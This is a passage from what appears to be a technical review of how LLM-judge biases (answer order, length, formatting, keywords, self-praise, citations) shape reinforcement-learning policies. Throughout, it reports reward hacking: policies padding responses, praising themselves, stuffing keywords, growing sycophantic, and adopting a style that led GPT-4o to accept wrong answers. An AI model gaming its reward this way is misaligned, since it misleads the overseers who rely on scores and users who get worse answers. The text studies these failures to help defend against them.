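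Kirin also reports that when the order bias was largest in training, the network was right 57.1% of the time if it judged replies in one random order and 64.7% if it judged both orders. Two epochs (passes through the training data) later, the bias had almost disappeared, and the figures were 65.1% and 65.3%. The network had seen replies in random order throughout training, so shuffling did not prevent the bias from appearing, although it may have helped to remove it later. This is one researcher's preprint about a small network rather than a prompted LLM judge, and Kirin did not train a policy on the network's scores.

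### How judges trained on shuffled orders behave

Xu and colleagues shuffled the order of the responses while training their judge, Rubric-ARM. They then tested it and several other judges on six sets of response pairs, once in the original order and once with every pair reversed. RRM-7B, an earlier judge, scored 75.8% on one set (PPE-IFEval) in one order and 29.6% in the other. With the orders mixed at random it scored 51.0%, no better than guessing. Reversing the pairs changed its accuracy by 22 points on average across the six sets, and Rubric-ARM's by 1.3.

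A small change in accuracy when the order is reversed doesn't always mean a small bias. If the better response comes first in half the pairs, a judge that always picks the first response scores 50% in either order. Reversing the order reveals a bias only on sets where the better response is mostly in the same position. PPE-IFEval and IFBench must be such sets, because RRM-7B's accuracy changed so much on both, by 44 points on IFBench. Rubric-ARM's accuracy changed by 1.0 points on PPE-IFEval and 1.6 on IFBench, which is good evidence that it has little order bias.

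Xu and colleagues say that shuffling greatly reduces position bias, but this is less clear because the judges they compared differ in many other ways. They did not train the same judge with and without shuffling.

The Rubric-ARM paper doesn't report training a policy with the order bias left in, but it does report training one with GRPO on Rubric-ARM's swap-averaged reward. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, the policy's win rate rose from 33.5% to 56.2%. After a correction for answer length, it rose only from 36.2% to 44.8%. The correction raised the untrained model's score and lowered the trained one's, which suggests that the policy's answers became longer. The paper doesn't report the lengths, but one would expect this pattern from a reward that corrects for answer order but not for length.

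Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, trained the judge more directly to ignore answer order. GRPO normally samples a group of judgments from one prompt. They sampled half the group from each order of the same pair and computed the advantages partly across the whole group, so the judge learned from both orders together. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult reasoning problems, their starting judge picked the same response in both orders 68.9% of the time. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 73.4% when correct answers were balanced between first and second place, and to 77.7% when the training data included both orders of every pair. Their method reached 81.1% and took half as long to train as GRPO on both orders.

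A more consistent judge is useful even in a pipeline that swap-averages, because a smaller $b$ makes the reward steeper and the tie zone narrower. But this judge still gives contradictory verdicts on nearly one pair in five, so swapping remains necessary. Xu, Zhou and colleagues tested the judge but did not train a policy with it.

The *Writing-Zero* judge shows how easily an order bias can change direction. Jia and colleagues started with judgments by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored the first response higher about 60% of the time. They kept only the pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders and fine-tuned their own judge on them. The new judge favoured the second response. Reinforcement learning on balanced data then brought the share of verdicts for the first response back towards 50%.

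The share still varied from one batch of training examples to the next, so Jia and colleagues weighted the judge's advantages. If the judge prefers the first response in 60 of 100 comparisons, its correct verdicts count 0.8 times as much when they favor the first response and 1.2 times as much when they favor the second. Their plots show less variance with the weighting, though they give no figures. The weighting is applied while the judge trains, before the policy's training begins. They did not compare policies trained with weighted and unweighted judges, so it's unclear whether the steadier judge gave a better reward.

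### The order of the options in a rubric

A judge that scores one response at a time can still have an order bias. Many rubrics list a description for each score from 1 to 5, so choosing a score is much like answering a multiple-choice question.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open models as judges of this kind. They gave each judge the same response under ten orderings of the five options, with every score appearing in every position equally often. A judge with no position bias would pick each position 20% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first position 28% of the time on a set of news summaries, while Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B picked each position close to 20% of the time.

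The ordering also changed which response ranked first. For each prompt with four candidate responses, they compared the ranking from the ten balanced orderings with the ranking from the standard ordering. The top response differed on 15% to 41% of prompts across all judges and datasets, and on 21% to 38% for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge. They attribute this to variation between responses, which can be large even when a judge has no overall preference for a position. Some of the changes may also come from broken ties, since a five-point scale often gives several responses the same score.

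The policy can't choose the order of the options, so the gradient argument applies here too. If the rubric lists the options in the same order for every response in a group, a uniform lift in scores cancels. But a judge that favors the last option may turn a deserved 4 into a 5, and GRPO then gives that response the same advantage as one that deserved the 5. Shuffling the options separately for each response would avoid a fixed distortion but add noise within the group. It is probably better to draw a few orderings for each group, score every response under all of them, and average the scores.

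A few orderings may be enough. Averaging over ten orderings improved agreement with human ratings, and three balanced orderings achieved 70% of that gain, while five achieved 87%. Repeating the standard ordering ten times gave 8%. Random orderings did about as well as balanced ones. The gains were clearest for the strongly biased judges. An instruction to ignore the order of the options left the bias almost unchanged.

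When a prompt asks for several scores at once, the order of the criteria also biases the scores. Moving a criterion such as coherence or relevance within the list changed its average score by up to 0.8 points on the five-point scale. Shuffling only the score options would not correct for this. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these scores, so the reversals measure how noisy a rubric reward could be, not how much a policy trained on it would lose.

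## What training does with length, tone, formatting and keywords

When a judge prefers long answers, each update makes long answers a little more probable. In a simple case, one can calculate how far this bias will move the policy and how much partly correcting it would help. The order in which the judge sees the answers adds noise to the reward but doesn't favour any response the policy could write.

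### How far the average length moves

Suppose the judge's score is the quality of a response plus a small bonus for every token:

$$r = q + w f$$

Here $q$ is the quality, $f$ is the length in tokens and $w$ is the bias coefficient. Suppose also that the reference model's lengths follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and that length has nothing to do with quality. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof of the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in that formula splits into a quality part, $e^{q/\beta}$, and a length part, $e^{wf/\beta}$. Only the length part changes the distribution of lengths, which becomes

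$$p(f) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(f-\mu)^2}{2s^2} + \frac{wf}{\beta}\right)$$

Completing the square gives another Gaussian with the same standard deviation and a new mean:

$$\mu + \frac{w s^2}{\beta}$$

*Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) describes a general rule that covers the Gaussian case. For a large class of distributions, a reward proportional to a feature keeps the distribution in its class and shifts one parameter by a fixed amount.

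If $s$ is 100 tokens, $w$ is 0.001 per token and $\beta$ is 0.1, the average response grows by 0.001 × 10,000 / 0.1, or 100 tokens. This growth is proportional to $s^2$, so if the policy's response lengths varied half as much, the average would grow by only a quarter as much.

Suppose a debiasing method removes 80% of the bias, leaving $w$ at 0.0002. The drift falls to 20 tokens. But if the developers also cut $\beta$ to a fifth, from 0.1 to 0.02, the drift returns to 100 tokens. They might well do this if the policy had improved too little, since a weaker penalty also lets quality rise further. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the same dependence for human raters' biases, which affect the best policy more when the penalty is smaller.

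The drift can also return without any change to $\beta$ if developers reset the reference model between training rounds, as in iterative GRPO. Each round then starts from the new average and adds another 20 tokens, so five rounds add 100. A partial correction therefore only delays the drift unless it reduces the coefficient to zero.

The delay is still useful. If quality also follows a Gaussian, with standard deviation $s_q$, it rises by $s_q^2/\beta$, so a weaker penalty increases both quality and length. With the smaller coefficient, the policy gains five times as much quality for each token it adds. This helps only while quality can still improve, and a response can nearly always get longer after its answer is already correct.

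GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which further weakens a partial correction. The table shows how much advantage a response gains from 100 extra tokens, assuming lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens.

| Bias coefficient | Quality has a standard deviation of 0.2 | Quality has a standard deviation of 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| 0.0002 (80% removed) | 0.10 | 0.71 |

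While responses differ a lot in quality, removing 80% of the judge's bias removes nearly 80% of the incentive to exploit it. Once responses are almost equally good, the same reduction removes only 28% of the incentive, because the remaining bias then accounts for half the variance in the scores.

The Gaussian assumption is also optimistic. Dymetman's proof requires the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference model to be finite, which it always is with a Gaussian. Real response lengths usually have a longer right tail. If that tail decays exponentially and the standard deviation is still 100 tokens, the average is infinite for the numbers in the example. No best policy then exists, because the objective keeps rising as the policy favors ever longer responses. In practice, the software's limit on response length or a judge that stops rewarding extra words would stop this growth.

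### Features that a response has or lacks

Many bias features are present or absent. A response contains a heading or it doesn't, and it ends with a friendly phrase or it doesn't. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how training changes the share of responses with a feature of this kind:

$$\Delta p = p(1-p)\,\frac{m_1 - m_0}{Z}$$

Here $p$ is the share before training, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses with and without the feature, and $Z$ is the average over all its responses. If the feature is unrelated to quality and earns a bonus $b$, the formula implies that training multiplies the odds of the feature by $e^{b/\beta}$.

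| Share before training | Best policy's share when the bonus equals β | Best policy's share when the bonus is 5 times β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 73% | 99% |
| 10% | 23% | 94% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 1.5% |

A rare feature becomes barely more common under weak training pressure but can come to appear in most outputs when the pressure is strong. As with length, cutting $\beta$ to a fifth has the same effect as making the bonus five times larger.

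The rule also explains why a hack can seem to appear suddenly. If its odds repeatedly grow tenfold, its share rises from 0.1% to 1%, then to 9%, 50% and 91%. A training curve would look flat at first and then climb steeply, even though the pressure stayed constant.

If responses with the feature also tend to be worse, $m_1$ shrinks, and the feature spreads only if the bonus outweighs the loss of quality. Shapira and colleagues tested this on sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user who is wrong. They wrote questions in which the user suggests a false answer or challenges a reply, collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

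They then used best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, as a stand-in for training that needs less compute. As N grew, sycophancy rose on questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. The direction of the bias can therefore vary between prompts, and a judge that looks unbiased on average may still push a policy towards sycophancy on some questions.

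### Training against a known bias

These formulas give the policy that training would reach if it ran to the end. To follow the process itself, Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, a training environment whose judge has a bias that they chose. Its reward is the sum of two parts:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

$J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's rubric score between 0 and 1. A second judge checks only for the chosen feature and sets $b$ to 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The bonus $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main runs. Qwen3.5-27B was both judges, and the policy, Qwen3-4B, was trained with GRPO.

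The "clean" score has no added bonus, but it may still reflect the ordinary judge's own biases. Two of the researchers scored a sample of responses by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average. That difference is small enough for the clean score to show the large divergences that the bonus caused.

They rewarded four features, one per run:

- Keywords: particular words or phrases, such as the "empower" family of words in one task and closings like "feel free" in the other.
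- Tone: blessings and other warm closing phrases.
- Self-praise: a statement that the response is good or meets the user's needs.
- Format: a fixed structure, such as exactly three headed sections.

Each feature had one run on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and one on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, for eight runs in total. Wang and colleagues dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which the average gap between the biased and clean scores had passed one threshold and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature had passed another. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and took the step that came up most often.

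The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. In those six, the biased score kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Onset step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Keywords | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Keywords | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
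| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | Not reported | None |
| HealthBench | Format | Not reported | None |

Some onsets depend heavily on the thresholds used to define them. Across twelve pairs of thresholds, the onset of formatting on VerInstruct ranged from step 301 to step 443, because the feature spread slowly. The onset of keywords on HealthBench was always between steps 91 and 95.

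Hacking also made the policies worse at the tasks they were trained on. The next table gives their scores on a benchmark close to each training task. The VerInstruct runs were scored on IFBench, a test of instruction following, and the others on HealthBench.

| Policy | VerInstruct runs (IFBench) | HealthBench runs (HealthBench) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained with no bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
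| Trained with keyword bonus | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Trained with tone bonus | No hacking | 43.2 |
| Trained with format bonus | 27.3 | No hacking |
| Trained with self-praise bonus | 23.7 | 36.1 |

On VerInstruct, all three hacked policies ended up scoring below the untrained model. On HealthBench, the keyword and tone policies kept a small part of the gain from clean training. Self-praise appeared late but did the most damage on both tasks, so a bias that appears late isn't necessarily mild.

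The damage was harder to see on general benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM compares pairs of answers, the self-praise policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the cleanly trained policy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the LLM judge also favors the hacked style. If so, developers who check a policy with a similar judge may miss a hack, or even mistake it for progress.

### Degrees of control

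All four features are policy-controllable, which is a yes-or-no property, but the policy began to exploit some within 100 steps and others after 400. Wang and colleagues describe this difference with two measures. *Discoverability* is how early the policy finds the bias, measured by the onset step. *Exploitability* is how quickly the policy increases the feature afterwards.

They link discoverability to the odds ratio in the table, which compares how common the feature is in successful responses (those with a clean score above 0.5) and unsuccessful ones. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both. The ratio would be 0.53 if, for example, 10% of successful responses and about 17% of unsuccessful ones praised themselves. A feature that tends to accompany good answers gets reinforced along with them, while one that accompanies bad answers first has to make up for their lower clean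 scores, as the formula of Shapira and colleagues would predict.

Within each task, a lower odds ratio always came with a later onset, but there were only six runs. The pattern is weaker in the runs that repeated two of the settings with other bonuses. At a bonus of 0.3, format on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than keywords on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79), yet its onset came later (step 316 against step 133). The same reversal occurred at a bonus of 1.0. These figures seem to conflict with Wang and colleagues' claim that the inverse relation held at every bonus size. The difference between the tasks may explain the reversal.

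The odds ratio also leaves out how common the feature is at the start of training, which probably matters a great deal. If one response in 1,000 has the feature and GRPO samples eight responses per prompt, only about one group in 125 contains it, so early learning depends on those rare samples. In a group of otherwise equal responses, the one with the bonus gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others gets −0.4.

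How exploitable a bias is depends more on what the policy can write. In five of the six hacked runs, the feature's incidence grew by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was format on VerInstruct. To see why, Wang and colleagues directly asked the untrained Qwen3-4B to produce each feature and had the matching judge check the results, over 300 trials.

| Feature | Responses that had the feature when asked for it |
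| --- | --- |
| Keywords | 100% |
| Tone | 98.7% |
| Self-praise | 95.0% |
| Format | 66.0% |

The small model had difficulty producing a strict structure even on request, so training plausibly needed longer to make that structure reliable. This explanation is likely but not established, because only one of the four features was hard to produce. It suggests that a larger policy would exploit a format bias faster.

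Discoverability and exploitability can be understood as degrees of control. A policy has a lot of control over a feature that already varies by chance in its responses and that it can reliably produce. The spread $s$ plays a similar part in the length formula, since a feature that hardly varies under the reference model hardly changes in training. To identify the most urgent biases, a developer therefore needs to know how much the policy's responses vary in each feature, as well as the judge's bias coefficients.

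### Larger and smaller bonuses

Wang and colleagues repeated two of the hacked settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. These runs are the closest CHERRL comes to testing partial debiasing.

| Bonus | Onset, keywords on HealthBench | Onset, format on VerInstruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 70 | 262 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 301 |
| 0.3 | 133 | 316 |

Cutting the bonus by 70%, from 1.0 to 0.3, delayed the hacking by 63 steps for keywords and 54 for format, but did not prevent it in either case. This is expected from the formulas for any correction that leaves part of the coefficient in place.

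Once a feature began to spread, the size of the bonus had less effect on how fast it spread. The format feature took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses at every bonus size. Keywords went from 20% to 60% in 18 to 20 steps with the two larger bonuses and in 29 steps with the smallest. GRPO's rescaling may partly explain this.

However, even the smallest bonus was nearly a third of the clean judge's scale. A good correction might leave a coefficient many times smaller, and CHERRL has no runs in that range. The delay there could well be longer than the training run.

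### What the two unhacked runs show

The biased and clean scores stayed close throughout training in two runs, one with a tone bonus on VerInstruct and the other with a format bonus on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues think these features are so rare in those settings that the policy didn't encounter them often enough to learn to exploit them. A model following precise instructions seldom closes with a blessing, and few medical answers have a rigid three-part structure. The researchers expect that longer training would have led to hacking, but they didn't extend the runs to check.

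With a tone bonus of the same size, the same policy model was exploiting the bonus by step 68 on medical questions but never did so on instruction-following tasks. Whether a policy finds a bias therefore depends on the prompts as well as the judge. A developer who trained only on VerInstruct might have concluded that the judge had no tone bias worth fixing, and would have discovered the mistake after adding medical questions. A run without exploitation shows only that the policy didn't find the bias in that many steps from that starting point, and the incentive to find it remains.

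### Policies that hacked ordinary judges

A separate judge that gives half a point for a blessing is artificial, so it matters whether policies also exploit the biases that judges already have. In one accidental case, a policy did. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a sweep of 16 training runs, covering four models and four mixtures of rewards. GPT-4o graded answers to factual questions against the correct answer, which was in its prompt. One run trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO only on HotpotQA questions. Its judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a question set it never trained on, stayed at about 5% for about 400 steps, then rose to about 95% within a few hundred more.

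The policy hadn't learned more facts. At the end of training, Su searched the responses to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions for the correct answer or its main words. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the responses correct, but only 6.7% of all responses contained the answer, slightly below the untrained model's 8.0%. Of the responses that GPT-4o accepted, 85% lacked the correct answer. The search misses correct answers that are worded differently, and it also found no match in some accepted responses from normal runs (12% for the untrained model). Su doesn't explain why GPT-4o accepted far fewer responses in this sample than the training curve indicated, but noise in the judge isn't the reason, since five repeat gradings gave between 32% and 34%.

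The policy had learned a style. On HotpotQA, 59% of its responses had markdown headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. Its responses were also much longer. To test whether the style alone could sway the judge, Su had GPT-4o add headers and bullets to the other models' responses without changing their answers, and those models' judged accuracy rose by 7 to 13 points.

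The same treatment raised the hacked policy's score by 10 points on SimpleQA and lowered it by 4 on HotpotQA. When Su repeated the test with a newer OpenAI model doing the reformatting, the hacked policy lost points on both sets, while the other models gained 12 to 17. Su takes this as a sign that the policy had already found nearly the best style for this judge. The newer model's results fit that interpretation better than GPT-4o's do. Su doesn't report checking that the reformatted responses kept their original answers, so some of the gains may have come from corrected facts.

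Only one run in 16 went wrong, and a larger model trained on the same questions with the same judge behaved normally. The long flat stretch followed by a sudden climb resembles the curve for a hard-to-find feature in CHERRL. Su later switched to a much shorter judging prompt and hasn't seen the problem again, but since it occurred in only one of 16 runs, its absence is weak evidence that the new prompt fixed it.

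None of CHERRL's bonuses was for length. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) provides better evidence on padding. Researchers trained a four-billion-parameter policy against deliberately weakened checkers while a program computed the exact reward for every response. The policy exploited one weakened checker by padding its responses and inflating its citations, as the researchers had predicted. In every repeat run, that policy ended with a lower true reward than one trained on the exact reward, and in most runs the difference was statistically significant. The weakened checkers were not LLM judges.

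Judges also make mistakes about content. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked these mistakes through training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B to judge whether each response met the criteria in a rubric. Every 25 steps, they asked three stronger models whether the policy had really met the criteria that its judge had newly marked as met.

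| Judge during training | Medical: new credits that all three models rejected | Science: new credits that all three models rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

GPT-4o-mini agreed with the three models on 83% of the medical criteria when it judged the untrained policy's responses. By the end of training, most of the credit it newly gave was wrong. It typically accepted half of a two-part requirement, credited a point that the response never stated, or accepted anything on the right topic. A policy can cause all of these errors by mentioning many relevant things without saying anything exact about them, which is keyword stuffing with ideas instead of words. The judge made more of these errors as training went on, but the mix hardly changed.

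On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

Training with the better judge still made answers longer. Judges preferred the trained policy to the original model when they used the rubric, but not when they judged without it. The trained policy covered more points, but its factual accuracy, relevance and conciseness declined. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is the rubrics, which mostly reward a response for including something and seldom penalise it for including something it should have left out. Even if a judge applies every criterion of such a rubric correctly, the policy can still get a higher reward by writing more.

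## Biases that are partly under the policy's control

A policy controls the length of its answers, while the software can randomize which answer the judge reads first. Many biases are harder to classify as inside or outside the policy's control. In some, the order of the answers changes how much the judge rewards a feature of the text. In others, the same cue comes from the software in one pipeline and from the policy in another.

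### An answer that always sits in the same slot

A constant bonus for first place doesn't affect what the policy learns, even if its answer always comes first. But the judge may also count some feature of the answer more heavily in one slot than in the other. Let $f(y)$ be the number of citations in an answer, and write the score as

$$r = q + w f(y) + b z + c\, z f(y)$$

Here $q$ is quality, $w$ is the bias coefficient for citations, and $z$ is +1 when the policy's answer comes first and −1 when it comes second. The new constant $c$ is how much the slot changes the value of a citation. The $bz$ term drops out of the policy gradient as before, but the last term contributes

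$$c\,\mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}\big[f\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

The final factor is the direction that raises the average number of citations fastest. Each citation is therefore worth $w + c\,\mathbb{E}[z]$ in training, and this value depends on how often the policy's answer comes first. The table shows it for two invented judges, both with $c = 0.1$.

| How often the policy's answer comes first | $\mathbb{E}[z]$ | Value of a citation if $w = 0.2$ | Value of a citation if $w = 0$ |
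| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 70% of the time | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Half the time | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Never | −1 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

An audit that judged every pair in both orders and averaged the results would find no citation bias in the second judge. But a pipeline that always put the policy's answer first would train the policy to add citations, and one that always put it second would train it to remove them. The policy never controls the slot, but when the slot is fixed, it can exploit the slot's effect on how the judge scores citations. When the slots are balanced, that effect averages out and only the ordinary coefficient $w$ remains.

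Several training pipelines do balance the order in which the judge sees the answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) picks one response from each group at random and compares every other response with it in both orders. *SERL* (2025), in which a model judges its own answers, swaps the two answers in half of the repeated comparisons.

*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) describes a design closer to the fixed slot, in which the reward model reads a fixed question about whether the policy's response is better than a reference answer. The researchers found a significant position bias in models that started from pretrained weights. They added a training penalty for inconsistent judgments but kept part of it small to preserve some difference between the positions. If the policy's reward comes from only one order of that question, any remaining interaction between position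 and content can affect what the policy learns.

Order effects vary with what the judge is comparing. Pan and colleagues note that position bias is strongest when two responses are close in quality. That pattern alone doesn't favour one feature over another. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, found that the preference for the first response also depends on the criterion. On a scale where zero means no preference, it was 0.20 when judges compared relevance and 0.06 when they compared naturalness.

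### Citations and answer order

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of an order effect that depends on a feature of the response. They built pairs of answers with the same content, 200 from HotpotQA and 200 from FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. One answer in each pair also displayed signs of evidence such as source titles or citation markers. The judge could choose either answer or call a tie, and a tie was correct.

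With an ordinary prompt on the HotpotQA pairs, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties. Answers with padding and no citations lost to the plain version at least 92% of the time, so extra length wasn't the reason judges preferred citations. Source titles alone won 58.8% of comparisons with GPT-5.5 as judge, 28.2% with Claude and 9.5% with DeepSeek.

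The size of the preference also depended on which answer came first. To check for a general order bias, Zhao and colleagues had Claude compare identical plain answers 1,200 times and DeepSeek 400 times. Both judges returned a tie every time. The researchers conclude that the order effect appears only when one answer displays citations.

The control rules out a constant bonus for first place. But identical answers are the easiest ties to recognise, so an order effect might also appear between plain answers that differ in some other way. Zhao and colleagues didn't run this control on GPT-5.5, whose rate of choosing the cited answer differed by only 2.7 percentage points between the two orders. They report larger gaps for Claude and DeepSeek but don't give the sizes.

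During training, a policy could exploit the citation preference whichever answer came first, because it can write citations. The order effect would strengthen or weaken this incentive only if the slots were unbalanced. For GPT-5.5, balancing them would barely reduce the incentive, since the cited answer won by more than 80 points in both orders.

Zhao and colleagues also measured the downside of telling a judge to ignore citations. They wrote five prompts of increasing strictness and tested them on 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but the one with citations left out a step in the supporting evidence. Two annotators both preferred the plain answer in 91 of these pairs. The table shows how often each judge chose the plain answer.

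| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Ignore citation formatting | Correctness first, then support | Tie if the final answers match | Two-step method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 99% | 2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 91% | 71.5% | 11% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 82.5% | 79% | 15% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 89.5% | 90% | 25.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 97% | 43% | 52% | 96.5% |

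The strictest prompt told the judges to call a tie whenever the final answers matched, so its low figures are expected. The third prompt's results are more worrying because it told judges to use the completeness of the support as a tiebreaker, yet Claude called a tie in 28.5% of comparisons and Gemma in 57%. The judges almost never went back to choosing the cited answer, but they stopped distinguishing the better answer from the worse one.

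In another 100 pairs, one answer was only slightly more specific than the other, and a tie was the right verdict. Human annotators mostly called these pairs ties, and the three commercial judges did so in at least 93% of comparisons under the second and third prompts. Zhao and colleagues call such ties calibrated. Calibrated ties do no harm, but the same prompts also produced ties on pairs where people saw a clear difference.

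In training, these lost distinctions would reduce the reward for real improvement. If a tie earned ½, as under Xu and colleagues' tie rule, then in about a fifth of comparisons a policy judged by DeepSeek under the third prompt would get no credit for supplying the missing step. With the ordinary prompt, the judges already chose the more complete answer almost every time, so the stricter prompts could improve very little on these pairs. They helped when the answers were nearly equal. On pairs whose answers differed only slightly, GPT-5.5 chose the worse, cited answer 50.5% of the time with the ordinary prompt and never with any of the stricter ones.

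The two-step method kept nearly all the distinctions. One call to the judge turns both answers into a fixed record of claims, supporting facts and missing steps, and a second call compares the records without access to the citations. It uses about four times as many tokens as a single call and costs more than five times as much. Zhao and colleagues warn that the first call may do part of the judging, because it has to identify what is missing. They tested judges on fixed pairs of answers and did not train a policy.

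### Multiple-choice questions

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that reward models that score a single response can be biased by the position of answer options within a question. They gave five reward models multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks and moved the correct answer through positions A to D. An unbiased model would be equally accurate at every position.

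All five models were biased by the order of the options. An older model based on DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option, and its accuracy on mathematics questions had a standard deviation of 27.7 points across the four positions. The four newer models preferred the first option to the last, by an amount that depended on the subject. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the standard deviation was 7.6 points on mathematics and 0.8 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The bias also appeared when the question listed the options in a sentence without letters. In that format, Skywork-Llama-8B was 24.3 points more accurate on mathematics questions when the correct option came at one end of the list than at the other.

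The software or the dataset sets the order of the options, just as the software sets the order of two responses. But the policy reads the options before it answers, so it can choose the first one. The reward model favours answers that name the first option, and the policy completely controls whether its answer does.

Suppose a judge gives 1 for the correct option, 0 for any other and a bonus of 0.2 for choosing option A, which is listed first. A policy that thinks C is 55% likely to be correct and A 45% likely would expect 0.55 for answering C and 0.65 for answering A, so training would push it towards A. If it were 90% sure of C, it would expect a higher reward for answering C. The bias would do the most harm on questions where the policy is unsure.

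Shuffling the options for each question wouldn't remove the policy's incentive to choose whichever option comes first, because the policy would see the new order. Shuffling two responses works because the software does it after the policy has finished writing. The equivalent here would be to show the judge the options in a different order from the one the policy saw, and to have the policy give its answer in words instead of a letter.

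*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) confirms that policies can learn such a shortcut. It used reinforcement learning on mathematics questions in which reward was deliberately linked to answer position. Many policies quickly shifted towards option A. On test questions with random answer positions, they still chose it too often and were less accurate. The timing and strength of the shift varied widely between models and between repeat runs. Because the link was artificial, the result doesn't show how often a judge's own bias would be strong enough to teach the same habit.

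Fein and colleagues did not train a policy on these rewards, and they note that developers rarely train reward models on multiple-choice questions. The bias probably matters more for ordinary requests that list alternatives, such as a question about which of three laptops to buy.

### Order inside a response

A policy also chooses the order of its sentences. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) describes a 1946 experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people judged a person from a list of descriptive words and gave more weight to the words they read first. If a judge does the same, a policy could raise its score by opening with its strongest claim. *When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) cites some evidence of this, a finding that judges that read both images and text give too much credit to earlier sentences when they check whether a description matches a picture.

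The policy fully controls the order of sentences within its answer. Swap-averaging doesn't remove a judge's preference for a particular sentence order, because it changes only the order of the answers. It is less clear that this preference is a bias, since putting the main point first often helps the reader. A fair test would reorder sentences whose order shouldn't matter, such as independent facts in a list, and check whether the score changes.

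The policy has more control if it writes several candidates in one output for a judge to compare. Seo's experiment shows how much the order of candidates can matter. For each of 300 prompts, a judge chose between three or four existing images, which it saw in three different orders. A judge with four billion parameters chose the first image in 48.8% of its calls, compared with 27.8% for random choice, and reordering the images changed its choice on 59.7% of prompts. A judge with eight billion parameters had almost no position bias.

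In Seo's experiment, software set the order of the images. If a policy wrote all the candidates itself, it would also set their order, and the judge's position bias would become one that the policy could control. If the reward were the quality of the candidate the judge picks, the policy would learn to put its best candidate first, which is harmless. But if the reward were a score for the whole list, the policy could learn to write one good candidate and fill the rest of the list with weak ones.

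Position bias also depends on how the judge compares candidates. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found the most position bias when judges assessed a whole list directly, and the least when they first worked out preferences between pairs. As a simpler protection, the software can split the output and shuffle the candidates before the judge reads them. This fails if the candidates refer to one another, for example if the third is presented as an improvement on the first.

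### Judges that prefer text like their own

A judge may prefer its own answers because it responds to their style, because a label tells it who wrote them, or because they are better. The policy can control the style and quality of its answers, and it can also control the label unless the software writes it.

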